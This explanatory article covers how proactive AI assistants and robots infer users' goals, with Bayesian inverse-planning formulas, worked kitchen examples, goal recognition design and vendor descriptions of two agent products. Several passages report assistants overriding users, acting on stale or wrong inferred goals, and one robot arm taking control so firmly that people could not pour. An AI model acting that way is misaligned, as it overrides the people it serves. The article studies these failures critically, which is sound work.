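# Where intent inference fails for AI assistants that act before being told

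## Assistants that act on a goal they have inferred

A proactive assistant helps, by suggesting or acting, without being explicitly asked. For example, a kitchen robot might switch the kettle on when it sees someone take two mugs from a cupboard, or a program might read a person's email, find two meetings at the same hour and draft a message to move one of them. The assistant has to infer what the person wants from what they did, then decide whether the guess is good enough to act on. A famous early failure was the Microsoft Office Assistant of the late 1990s, an animated paper clip that offered help with letters. A language model with access to someone's inbox, calendar and bank card can now carry out much of what it guesses they want, so a wrong guess can do more harm than an unwanted suggestion.

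Researchers call it *goal recognition* when an assistant infers only a person's aim from their behaviour (coffee for two), and *plan recognition* when it also infers the steps the person intends to take (kettle, then mugs, then milk). The difference matters because a robot that has inferred only the aim may reach for the milk at the same time as the person.

One way to infer a goal is *inverse planning*, which starts from what someone did and works out which goal would have led a planner to do it. Putting two mugs on the counter makes good sense as a step toward coffee for two, less sense as a step toward coffee for one, and none as a step toward watering the plants. A formula turns these judgements into probabilities. To make them, the system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, and it can be wrong about both.

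How an observer should interpret behaviour also depends heavily on whether the person is trying to be understood. In *keyhole recognition*, she does not know that anyone is reading her behaviour, or takes no account of it, and the observer has only what it happens to see. In *intended recognition*, she acts so that the observer will understand her. She points at a mug, or reaches for it in a wide arc to show that she does not want the glass beside it. If she points only at the mug, the observer can infer that she does not want the glass as well, because she would have pointed at that too. The same inference is a mistake in keyhole recognition, because she has no reason to make her goals clear.

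Most of what an assistant finds in a kitchen or an inbox is keyhole evidence, left by people who weren't trying to tell it anything. They write emails to their colleagues, not to the software. The distinction between keyhole evidence and deliberate signals blurs over time, though. Someone who learns that the robot lays the table whenever she puts out a plate may start putting out a plate to get the table laid.

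### How much the assistant has to work out

*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) sorts robot helpers into three levels according to what the robot does not know. A robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can draw on the room's current state and history. The levels differ only in whether the robot also knows the user's goal and the user's own policy, her particular way of reaching a goal.

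At level 0, reactive assistance, the robot knows both the goal and how the person will pursue it. This is realistic only in rigid settings, such as a production line where the worker follows a fixed order, or a job with a fully specified goal that the robot does alone. At level 1, collaborative proactive assistance, the robot knows the goal but not how the person will pursue it. For example, it knows that they are building a bookcase together, but has to learn from her past behaviour whether she starts with the shelves or the frame. At level 2, unprompted proactive assistance, the robot knows neither, and must work out what would be useful from what it sees in the room and the person's past behaviour.

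An ordinary request does not put an assistant at level 0, although the word "reactive" can suggest that it does. Someone who asks for a flight to Lisbon has stated the goal but not the time, the airline or how much she minds a stopover. Even the goal may be imprecise. Patel and Chernova think an assistant can realistically know it exactly only in industrial work with concrete, repetitive tasks. A request therefore leaves less to infer, but many of the errors in unprompted help also occur in requested help, in a milder form.

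Patel and Chernova argue for level 2 because it is the only level that frees users from the work of telling a robot what to do. They cite user studies in which people would rather have a robot learn their habits by watching than instruct it constantly. This is a good reason to want unprompted help, but it is not yet evidence that such help works.

Existing systems attempt level 2 in two ways. Some infer a person's current goal from her recent actions and then plan toward it. These systems can help only with a task she has already begun, and if they treat all users alike, they can't predict that a particular person will want coffee at eight in the morning. Others learn a person's routine from weeks of observation, predict her next action and perform it themselves, without inferring a goal. They can make the coffee on time, but they don't represent why she wants it, so they may still make it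 on a morning when that reason no longer applies.

An assistant's level does not determine how boldly it acts. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate scale for that, called intervention depth. An assistant may *prepare*, gathering material without showing it or changing anything; it may *suggest*, giving the user something to review; or it may *execute*, acting without further confirmation. A level 1 assistant that executes can do a lot of damage even though it knows the goal perfectly well, while a level 2 assistant that only prepares is acting cautiously.

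### Five links, and what breaks at each

Whether the assistant is a robot arm or an email agent, it observes, infers the user's goal, decides and acts, and then the user responds.

Observation fails when the record has gaps or errors. An email agent sees the invitation to a meeting but not the phone call that cancelled it. A robot in a shared kitchen attributes one person's actions to another. Even a perfect record is only a flat sequence of actions, as Patel and Chernova point out. Someone cooking supper may also let the cat out and answer the door, and the system has to work out which actions belong together and which aren't part of any relevant goal.

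An assistant may infer the wrong goal because several goals fit the same actions. The person may also plan badly and act in ways that don't serve her goal, or she may have changed her mind since acting. Her real goal may also be missing from the list the assistant considers. Patel and Chernova know of no earlier system that draws up its own list of goals, and whoever does so must decide how specific the goals should be. "Pick up an apple" explains very little about a person, while "make breakfast" explains more but may not specify what the robot should fetch.

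A correct inference can still lead to a bad decision. In an example from Oh and colleagues, an agent notices at 9 p.m. that a researcher's paper lacks an executive summary and some ablations, which are experiments that remove one component of a system to see what it contributed. She needs both, but she is busy with her main experiments, which use the same processors, and an agent that started at once would slow that work down. The better choice is to run the ablations overnight and show her the summary for review when she is next at work. However, Patel and Chernova warn that when there are many possible goals, a system that waits until one stands out may have no time left to help.

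An assistant can also fail by carrying out an action badly, as when a robot drops the mug or an agent books the wrong Thursday. Oh and colleagues distinguish this from pursuing work the user does not value. The distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies, since a better gripper does not help a robot that is fetching the wrong thing.

The last link is the user's response, which feeds back into the first. She may accept the help, ignore it, correct it, undo it or turn the assistant off, and the assistant may or may not observe this. It may take her silence for approval when she did not notice the help. It may also mistake its own influence for her habits. For example, it may put out the blue mug every morning and then record that she always uses the blue mug.

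Research on robots that act unprompted has mostly left out how people respond to what the robot does. Researchers tested earlier methods on recorded data or on simulated people who did not react to the robot. When Patel and Chernova used a language model to simulate a person who adapts to the robot, the earlier methods performed far worse, and some added more work than they saved. The simulated person may not adapt as real people do, so the result is better evidence that the old tests were inadequate than that the methods would fail in real households. There is less evidence from real people. In a scenario-based study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust dropped sharply after a single mismatch between how far the assistant went and how far the participant wanted it to go, even when the outcome was correct. Returning to the participant's preferred level did not necessarily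 restore trust.

These failures look much alike from the outside. A person who comes back to a boiling kettle she did not want cannot tell whether the robot missed something, misinterpreted the mugs, or interpreted them correctly and acted too soon. A single success rate does not distinguish between these causes either.

### Measuring help and override

To say that an assistant helped is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Patel and Chernova write this down as follows. Let *V* be the total value of the goals the person completes, and *C* the total cost of the actions spent on them. Take both totals for the history with the robot in it, take both again for the history in which she acts alone, and subtract. If ΔV is the change in value and ΔC the change in cost, the worth of the robot's presence is

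ΔV − ΔC

Suppose someone needs twelve trips to lay a table, and a robot makes five of them for her. The robot also brings two soup bowls, one at a time, but there is no soup, so she makes two trips to put them back. She makes nine trips instead of twelve and ends up with the same table, so ΔV is 0 and ΔC is −3. This counts the robot's own effort as zero, a common assumption in robotics. Now suppose she was clearing the table to do her taxes on it. The robot brings five things and she carries all five back, so ΔC is +5 and she would have been better off without the robot.

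An *override* is an assistant's action that prevails over what the user is currently trying to do, or that she must counter or undo. Counting overrides does not measure an assistant's net help. At the dinner table, two of the robot's seven trips were overrides, but the robot still helped overall. An assistant can also be a net loss without overriding anyone, by producing summaries that take more time to read than they save.

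Both measurements have weaknesses. Experimenters can't observe what would have happened without the assistant, so they must estimate it with a control condition or a simulation. A count of undone actions misses every override that the user tolerates; she may decide to leave the soup bowls where they are. Value and cost also vary from person to person. Patel and Chernova rightly let the cost of an action depend on whether the person enjoys it. By that standard, a robot that cooks dinner for someone who was looking forward to cooking does harm that a count of trips misses. Many experiments measure only *speedup*, how much faster a person finishes a task with the assistant than alone. Speedup is easy to measure when the experimenter has set the task, but it doesn't show whether the task was the one the person wanted.

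### Dots and Muse

Two of the largest AI companies now sell assistants of this kind. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI announced dots at its developer conference three weeks later. According to Meta (2026), Muse makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details a user has mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video she saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or propose a menu for her dinner party. Once she has given it a goal, it keeps working after she closes the app, and it can fill in forms and negotiate for her. It checks with her before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate program called Sentinel controls Muse's access to the internet by allowing each action Muse proposes, blocking it or referring it to the user.

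Dots "find ways to help before you ask", according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A dot may notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or see that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and look up the shop's price-match policy. It does this unasked, but starts the refund request only once the user approves. Users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The rule for spending is stricter. When OpenAI gave dots a digital wallet in November, Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint. Steele also reported that OpenAI intends to give the agents more control eventually.

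These descriptions come from the vendors, who picked the examples for a launch. If they are accurate, much of what both products do is level 1 work, in which the user states a goal and the agent pursues it. The unprompted work is level 2, and in most of the companies' examples the agent only prepares or suggests something. The approvals they describe are mainly for actions with outside effects, such as sending a message or spending money. How sure the agent is of the goal is a separate matter, and a mistaken goal can shape everything the agent prepares before the user sees a request to approve. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned of one such mistake in Pulse, the 2025 forerunner of dots, which might give users tips for a project they had already completed. This is a *stale goal*, one that the assistant still pursues after the person has finished, dropped or replaced it.

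When an agent no longer asks before acting, an outdated goal does more harm than an outdated tip, which wastes only a glance. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger who has tried both products and likes them, writes that many early adopters already let such agents handle certain tasks automatically in the background.

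## How a goal is computed from behaviour

All of these assistants must infer what a person wants from what she did. The oldest method uses a *plan library*, in which an engineer lists in advance the goals people pursue in a kitchen and the plans for reaching each one. Breakfast may consist of toast or cereal, and making toast consists of taking bread, slicing it and using the toaster. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, liken this kind of goal recognition to parsing. The program looks for a goal whose plans could have produced the actions it observed, much as a parser looks for a grammatical structure that could have produced a string of words.

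A system with a plan library can recognise only the plans that somebody thought to include, so toasting bread under the grill may match no entry. Combined goals are also hard to recognise, because separate recipes do not show how to merge their steps. A person who is making breakfast and packing a lunch, for example, may take the bread out once for both.

### Replacing the library with a planner

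Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) replaced the library with a *planner*, a program that searches for a low-cost sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The planner needs a description of the domain that states which facts hold at the start and what each action requires, changes and costs. Nobody has to list the ways of making toast, because the planner can work them out from what knives, grills and toasters do. Their later paper, *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016), showed that a library can be translated into a domain description, so the change loses little.

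Their first method kept a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it contained the observed actions in the right order. In their example, an observer sees someone go from room A to room B and, some unseen moves later, from room F to room G. The person could be heading for room C, I or K. The method discards C because no shortest route there includes both moves. It keeps both I and K and does not rank them.

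The method also assumes that people never waste a step. In a later example from Ramírez and Geffner, a walker crosses an 11 by 11 grid toward one of six goals, wandering a little on the way. Her path doesn't follow a shortest route to any of them, so the method rules out all six, including the one she reaches.

A year after the first paper, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. For each goal G, the planner runs twice. One run finds the lowest-cost plan for G that includes the observed actions O, and the other finds the lowest-cost plan for G that leaves out at least one of them. Let D be the first cost minus the second. D is negative if including all the observed actions makes reaching G less costly, and positive if it makes reaching G more costly.

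To turn D into a probability, Ramírez and Geffner assume that people follow cheap plans more often than expensive ones, and that the chance of a plan falls exponentially as its cost rises. The probability of O given G is then proportional to exp(−β × cost with O), and the probability of not seeing O is proportional to exp(−β × cost without O). These two probabilities must add up to one, which gives

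P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × D))

The positive number β (beta) sets how reliably the cheaper plan wins. When D is zero, the likelihood is one half whatever β is.

So far this is the probability of the behaviour given the goal, and the assistant needs the reverse. Bayes' rule supplies it. The *prior* P(G) is the probability of a goal before anyone has seen the person act, and the *posterior* P(G|O) is its probability afterwards:

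P(G|O) = P(O|G) × P(G) / Σ P(O|G′) × P(G′)

The sum runs over every goal G′ on the list, so the posteriors always add up to one.

### Table or lunchbox

Suppose a helper sees a person take a fork from the kitchen drawer. The person may be setting the table (goal A) or packing a lunchbox (goal B). The helper has no reason to favour either goal, so each has a prior of 0.5. Each step has a penalty of 1, and β is 1.

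Setting the table takes 10 steps with the fork from the drawer. The only other fork is dirty and in the sink, so she would have to pick it up, wash it and dry it, which takes three steps instead of one. The shortest plan that avoids the drawer therefore takes 12 steps. D is 10 − 12 = −2, and the likelihood is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881.

The lunchbox will hold a sandwich, which she can eat with her fingers. Packing it takes 11 steps without the fork and 12 with it, so D is 1 and the likelihood is 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.269. Bayes' rule then gives the table a posterior of

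0.881 × 0.5 / (0.881 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.5) = 0.766

and the lunchbox the remaining 0.234. The two likelihoods do not add up to one and need not, because each is conditional on a different goal. Their ratio is what counts: the fork multiplies the odds of table against lunchbox by about 3.3. Had the helper thought a lunchbox four times as likely to begin with, say because it was half past seven on a school morning, the lunchbox would still be the better guess after the fork.

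Ramírez and Geffner compare the shortest plan that includes the observed actions with the shortest one that avoids them, rather than with the shortest plan overall. This separates goals that make the actions necessary from goals that merely allow them. Suppose someone on a grid, who can move only up, down or sideways, takes one step up. One possible goal lies straight above her and two more lie above her to the left and right. The step is on a shortest route to all three, but only the goal straight above makes it necessary, since she could reach either of the others just as quickly by starting sideways. Avoiding the step would add two moves to her route to the goal straight above and none to her routes to the others, so with β at 1 the likelihoods are 0.881, 0.5 and 0.5. This is sensible, but it also means that someone who starts upward on a shortest route to the left-hand goal will at first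 seem to be heading for the one straight above.

As Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge, the formula also takes a shortcut: it uses only the best plan of each type and ignores how many equally good ones there are. If there were four equally good ways to set the table and only one went through the drawer, the formula would give the fork a likelihood of 0.5, although a count of the plans gives 0.25. Everyday tasks often have many equally good plans, so the error could well be common in a home.

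Tests of the method covered six domains, including a kitchen. There, the program had to infer whether someone was making breakfast, lunch or dinner from the objects they took and the appliances they used, without seeing intermediate steps such as making toast. With 30% of the actions sampled, the right meal was among the top-ranked goals in 93% of problems, and with half or more sampled, it was in all of them. An optimal planner took between 78 seconds and eight minutes per problem. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found was just as accurate and took under two seconds. The fast planner didn't do as well in every domain. On a puzzle with 20 possible words to spell in blocks, the right word was among its top-ranked goals only 73% of the time, even when it was given every action.

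These results are good, with two reservations. Even with every available observation, the kitchen program left an average of about one and a half of the three meals tied for first place. The researchers also took the observed actions from plans for a known goal rather than from real people, so the tests show that the method can recover a goal from a planner's actions, which is easier than recovering one from a person's.

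### Inverse planning, one action at a time

In psychology, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) described a similar calculation in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. They proposed that people infer each other's goals by *Bayesian inverse planning*, which uses Bayes' rule and a model of a roughly rational agent to work backwards from actions to goals.

Ramírez and Geffner compare two whole plans, whereas Baker and colleagues assign a probability to each action as it comes. A person in state s who is pursuing goal G chooses action a with probability

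P(a|s, G) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is minus the expected cost of reaching G if she starts with a, and the sum runs over the actions a′ open to her. This is the *Boltzmann* model. A *Boltzmann-rational* person makes random errors but picks better actions more often than worse ones. Suppose she has two actions that lead to the goal, one at a total cost of 4 and the other at a cost of 6. She takes the lower-cost action with probability 0.5 if β is 0, 0.881 if β is 1 and 0.998 if β is 3. With only two options, the Boltzmann formula is the same as Ramírez and Geffner's, with D as the difference in cost. The observer multiplies the probabilities of the successive actions to get the likelihood of the whole sequence, then applies Bayes' rule as before.

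In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes, each with three marked goals. When the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had an unbroken wall in the middle and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap, people rated one of the goals beyond it as less likely, since a dot heading there would have taken the shortcut. They did not do this when the dot took the same path round an unbroken wall. The model gives the same pattern because the probability of an action depends on what else the agent could have done.

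Across the whole experiment, the ratings correlated at 0.82 with a model in which the dot keeps one goal throughout, and at 0.97 with a version in which the goal can change. A simple rule that considers only the dot's last move reached 0.96, which makes the 0.97 weaker support for the changing-goal model. The rule did worse mainly on trials designed to reveal its weakness, in which the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier path was clear. A more important limitation for an assistant is that the correlations measure agreement with human observers, not whether the observers were right about where the dot was going. A robot that matched human judgments exactly would therefore make the same mistakes.

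### The cost of keeping up

The calculation for the fork needed four runs of a planner, two for each goal. An assistant that watches someone live has to repeat these runs after each new action, so 20 goals and 50 observed actions require 2,000 runs. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) reduces this to at most 1,020 runs, and to only 20 if the program never has to revise its plans. It does this by leaving out the plan that avoids the observed actions. Each goal's score is the cost of its ideal plan divided by the cost of the best plan that includes the observations, and the scores are scaled to add up to one.

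For the fork, this formula gives 10/10 = 1 for the table and 11/12 = 0.917 for the lunchbox, or 0.52 and 0.48 after scaling. The ranking is unchanged, but the table's probability has dropped from 0.77 to 0.52. The drop doesn't matter if the formula is used only to rank goals, as Vered and Kaminka use it. But a helper told to fetch the plates once it is 70% sure would move under the earlier formula and not under this one.

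Baker and colleagues' method is even more demanding because it requires the value of every action in every state for every goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) calls computing these values in advance "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems. The paper's own program models people as planning only a few steps ahead, so it can extend its hypothetical plans a little at a time as new actions arrive.

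Pereira and colleagues avoid repeated planning. Before the observation starts, their program extracts each goal's *landmarks*, the facts or actions that every plan for that goal must include. For example, every plan for setting a table must include putting something on it. In its simplest form, the program then scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the person has already reached, which takes little more than counting. However, it ignores evidence from optional actions, such as taking a fork from the drawer when another fork would do.

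### Where the candidate goals come from

All these methods start from a fixed list of goals. The computation grows with the length of the list, because the program must plan for every goal or at least extract each goal's landmarks. That is manageable for a robot that helps with twenty household tasks. For an assistant that reads email, even writing the list seems infeasible.

Neural networks shift computation to the training stage. GRNet (2023) learns from many example plans in one domain to predict the goal directly from a partial sequence of actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fast and accurate once trained, but it needs training data from the domain where it will be used. Other networks generate the possible goals themselves. *MindZero* (2026), for instance, trains a language model that accepts images as well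 as text to output several possible goals with a probability for each, without doing the Bayesian calculation.

The third option is to give a general-purpose language model a record of what the person did and ask what her goal is. This requires no list, domain description or special training, and takes a single call. The answer is a guess based on what people usually do, and the model generates any probability attached to it rather than calculating it by comparing plans.

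Gusmão and colleagues tested how well such guesses follow the evidence. They gave four language models a list of goals, 14 on average, and asked each model to score every goal. For comparison, they ran Pereira and colleagues' landmark method on the same problems. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those ranked highest.

| Program | Correct with 10% of actions visible | Correct with all actions visible | Average time per problem |
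|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% | 3–4 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 98–134 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 15–17 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 9–11 seconds |

The fourth model, a small version of Qwen 3.5, often returned no usable answer. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model with public weights, looks better than the landmark method when evidence is scarce largely because it hedged. With a tenth of the actions visible, it named an average of 4.9 goals as joint favourites, against 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o is the most worrying case for an assistant because it did no better after seeing the whole plan than after seeing a tenth of it, so it was relying on what such plans usually achieve rather than on what this agent did. It also tended to favour whichever goal came first on the list.

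GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's best at the time of the tests but no longer is, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do. The prompt also put the scores before the explanation, which may have made some models do worse. GPT-OSS-20B wrote six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, probably because it reasoned at length before answering. This may be why it did better, but length alone isn't enough to improve results, since Qwen wrote even more.

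This experiment and Ramírez and Geffner's both measured how often the true goal ranked first, but not whether the probabilities were accurate. A program can rank goals well while its probabilities are far off. An assistant that acts when it is 77% sure therefore needs testing to confirm that such guesses are correct about 77% of the time.

Several recent systems still use Bayes' rule but have a language model do part of the work. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the model replaces the planner. For each goal on a list, it generates actions that a person with that goal might take and compares them with what the user did. A language model can also supply the list of goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method called GOOD, which infers goals from conversation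 alone. A language model plays the user under each candidate goal to estimate how likely the user's words would be, and the program adds and removes candidates as the conversation goes on.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) goes further and drops both the planner and the goals. A language model writes short programs that might describe a person's behaviour, and Bayesian inference weights each one by how well it predicts the person's actions. This seems well suited to habits, which people follow without planning. But it has the same weakness as assistants that learn routines, because a program can predict what someone does without including any reason for it.

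### What the calculation takes for granted

*Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) is unusually explicit about its assumptions. The observer is a police force trying to stop a fugitive from leaving a city. The paper assumes that the police have a list of possible goals that includes hers, know what she can do, and see everything she does. It also assumes that she follows a rational plan and that neither her plan nor her goal changes. The paper says most of these assumptions are common in research on goal recognition or in its applications. They are perhaps more plausible for a fugitive leaving a city than for someone doing odd jobs in her kitchen.

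The basic calculation treats the goal as fixed, because an action from ten minutes ago counts as much as the latest one. One way to relax this assumption is Baker and colleagues' version, in which goals can change. The Boltzmann model of rationality allows for errors, but only random slips that become rarer as their consequences get worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it leaves out the difficulty of planning, which can lead people to follow a bad plan consistently.

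The step counts are only as accurate as the helper's model of the world. Suppose there is a clean fork on the drying rack that the helper cannot see. Setting the table without opening the drawer then takes 10 steps instead of 12, so the likelihood of the drawer fork should fall from 0.881 to 0.5, and the posterior for the table from 0.766 to 0.65. But if the person hasn't noticed the clean fork either, 0.766 is still correct, because she plans according to what she believes. Baker and colleagues' model avoids this complication by assuming that the agent can see everything.

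Trained networks and language models also rely on these assumptions, even though nobody has written them down. If a network is trained on the output of an efficient planner, its training data contains no examples of people hesitating. A language model's training data may describe thousands of kitchens, but not the household that keeps its clean forks in a jar by the window.

The assumption that the list of goals is complete is the hardest one for the helper to check. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard definition of the problem requires the true goal to be on the list. If the true goal is missing, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals. Someone who takes a fork from the drawer to scrape out a tin of cat food is neither setting the table nor packing a lunchbox, but the helper still assigns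 a 77% probability to her setting the table.

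## When the same actions fit several goals

Someone fills the kettle, switches it on and takes down two mugs. She may be making tea or coffee, and the steps so far are the same for both. Her actions are therefore equally likely under either goal, and Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. A faster planner or a larger neural network would do no better, because the ambiguity is in the task. Knowing that she usually drinks coffee in the morning would help, but she may want tea today.

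A step that fits two goals can favour the one that requires it, but it can't rule out the other. The layout of the goals also matters. Vered and Kaminka's recognition programs did worse when the goals lay close together.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, proposed a way to measure this ambiguity before anyone has acted. They call a sequence of actions *non-distinctive* if it could begin optimal plans for two different goals. The *worst-case distinctiveness* of a task, or wcd, is the length of the longest such sequence. Despite the name, a high value is bad, because wcd is the largest number of steps a person who wastes no effort can take while her goal remains ambiguous.

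In a simple example, a kitchen floor is divided into squares, with a door in the middle of one wall. From the door, the fridge is three squares forward and two to the left, and the cupboard is three forward and two to the right. A person moves one square at a time and never diagonally, so her shortest route to either takes five steps, three forward and two sideways, in any order. A shortest route to either place can therefore begin with three steps forward. No shortest route to the cupboard includes a step left, and none to the fridge includes a step right, so three steps forward is the longest beginning they can share, and the wcd is 3.

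The worst case may be rare, since only one of the ten shortest routes to the fridge begins with three steps forward. If she chose among the ten at random, she would take at least one shared step with probability 0.6, at least two with probability 0.3 and all three with probability 0.1. She would therefore take one shared step on average, which is the sum of these probabilities. *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) added an expected-case measure that weights each goal by how likely it is to be the true one. Such averages are probably a better guide than the worst case for an assistant in daily use, unless a single mistake would be very serious.

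At the other extreme, the whole plan for one goal can be the beginning of the plan for another. A plan for beans on toast may start with every step of a plan for toast. Someone who wants only toast will then have finished making it before her actions show that she doesn't want beans.

This ambiguity is a problem for an assistant because help is most valuable at the start. A robot that could identify a person's goal as she came through the door could save her all five steps to the fridge. If she walks straight ahead, the robot can't tell where she is going until her fourth step, when only one step is left to save. Similarly, in Keren and colleagues' example, a passenger can take four of the six steps to an airport gate before she has to turn toward it.

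The robot can do some useful work in the meantime. Tea and coffee both need boiling water, so switching on the kettle is right either way. Once the robot runs out of shared steps, it has to act on a guess, wait, or interrupt her with a question.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Waiting for more evidence is sensible only if the true goal is among the goals the assistant is considering. If it isn't, more evidence can make the assistant more confident in a wrong one.

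Suppose a robot knows two goals, A and B, and the person is pursuing neither. Her actions fit both goals badly, but A slightly better, with each action having a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.1 under B. After seven actions, the likelihood is 0.0000128 for A and 0.0000001 for B. With equal priors, the posterior for A is 128/129, or 99.2%. Someone who was pursuing A might take actions with a probability of 0.8 each, which would give a likelihood of 0.21, about 16,000 times that of the observed actions. The posterior doesn't reflect this poor fit, because it depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods under A and B. The robot has a *misspecified model*, which means the model's form is wrong and more data may not correct it.

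Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, built a method that looks at the absolute fit as well. In their setting, a person steers a robot arm, and the robot mixes in its own movement toward the goal it has inferred. Most such systems fix β, the number that sets how reliably people choose cheap actions. Zurek and colleagues' robot instead estimates a separate β for each known goal from how well the person's path suits that goal:

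β = (t × k) / (2 × excess cost)

Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in which the robot moves. To find the excess cost, the robot takes the path she has followed, adds the cheapest way to finish from where she is now, and subtracts the cost of the cheapest path from the start. After ten time steps in two dimensions, an excess of 2 gives a β of 5, and an excess of 20 gives a β of 0.5. (The version they used adds a constant to the excess cost, so that a perfect path does not make β infinite.)

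The user's share of control is 1/β, capped at 1, using the β for the most likely goal. When β is 5, she has a fifth of the control and the robot has the rest. She has full control when β is 0.5. If β is below a threshold for every known goal, the robot infers that her goal is missing from its list. It then asks her to demonstrate the task, learns a cost function from the demonstrations and adds the new goal.

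To compare this with the usual calculation, the researchers had the arm follow an ideal path to a goal the robot did not know. The posterior probability of one of the known goals quickly went to 1, so a robot that shared control according to this probability would have left the user with no control. The β estimates stayed low enough to leave her in full control.

They then tested the method on 11 people, most with a technical background, who used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm. The robot knew the goal in the first task but not in the second. In the third, the person had to pour from a cup at a place the robot did not know, and the robot also lacked the skill of pouring. Participants did each task without help, with the new method, and with an older method that takes more control as the arm nears the predicted goal. When the robot knew the goal, the new method was about as good as the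 older one, and it led to fewer key presses and smaller errors than no help. On the two unfamiliar tasks, the new method led to fewer key presses and smaller errors than the older one, but before learning it was almost the same as no help because the robot left control to the person.

The older method sometimes pulled the arm to the wrong goal so strongly that people could not pour at all. These failed attempts scored well on smoothness of movement because the robot had overridden the user's uneven steering.

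After five demonstrations of each unfamiliar task, the new method reduced effort on both, but it made the path more efficient only for pouring. Participants rated every method poorly on these tasks except the new one after the demonstrations. Their ratings show that people don't experience getting control back as help, even though it prevents harm.

The study was small and used a simulator, but the comparison is convincing because the older method fails for a reason the mathematics predicts. The check can still go wrong in both directions. As Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, a very clumsy person pursuing a known goal may look like someone with a new one. The opposite mistake happens when an unlisted goal begins like a listed one. Someone who takes a fork from the drawer to scrape out a tin of cat food has so far acted just like a person setting the table, so a check on fit doesn't detect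 the difference.

A language model that reads email has no written list of goals, but it can make a similar mistake. In *Position* (2026), Kaur, Lyu and Shah argue that proactive agents generally choose actions within a task they have already assumed, so low uncertainty may only mean confidence in an incomplete picture. For example, an agent that sees someone comparing flights to Lisbon may be uncertain only about which airline she will choose, when she is actually checking a colleague's expense claim. Kaur and colleagues add that acting early can change the situation in ways that hide the mistake. They propose that agents reason about what they might be missing, though their evidence is a survey of existing designs rather than an experiment. Zurek and colleagues' check is more concrete, but it needs a cost function for every known goal, which an email agent usually lacks.

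### Changing the room

When the true goal is on the list, a designer can use *goal recognition design*, which means changing the environment so that the goals separate sooner. In the kitchen, a trolley could block the first step forward from the door. Every shortest route would then begin with a step to the left or right, which reveals the goal at once. The routes would still take five steps, but the wcd would fall from 3 to 0. Keren and colleagues do the same in their airport with a single barrier, which reduces the wcd from 4 to 0. They allow only changes that leave the best plan for each goal as short as before, and among the changes that reduce the wcd most, they choose the smallest.

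This removes some of the user's routes but doesn't slow her down. However, the guarantee holds only if she always takes an optimal route, her actions have predictable results, and the system observes everything she does.

Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, tested the first of these assumptions on people. They had 200 online participants navigate 6-by-6 grids. A model that assumed people take the shortest route predicted only 71% of held-out participants' moves, while a neural network trained on other participants' moves predicted 84%. The researchers then used the network to redesign 30 grids and recruited another 200 people to try the original grids and several redesigns. The routes of people with different goals overlapped least in the grids redesigned around real behaviour, and a Bayesian program inferred people's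 goals most accurately there.

This is good evidence that redesign can work on people who don't plan perfectly. But the researchers allowed up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares, and few people would let a robot rearrange their kitchen that much. They also limited only the number of changes, not the length of the resulting routes.

Virtual barriers are easier to move than physical ones. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung, Luebbers and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, 12 people sorted cubes with a robot arm while wearing a headset that showed thin barriers on the table. The robot had to predict which cube a person was reaching for so that it could take a different one. Its predictions during the first half of a reach were significantly more accurate with optimised barriers and cube positions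 than with cubes arranged by colour and shape. However, people had to wear the headset and reach around the virtual barriers, and the researchers did not measure whether this was tiring or distracting.

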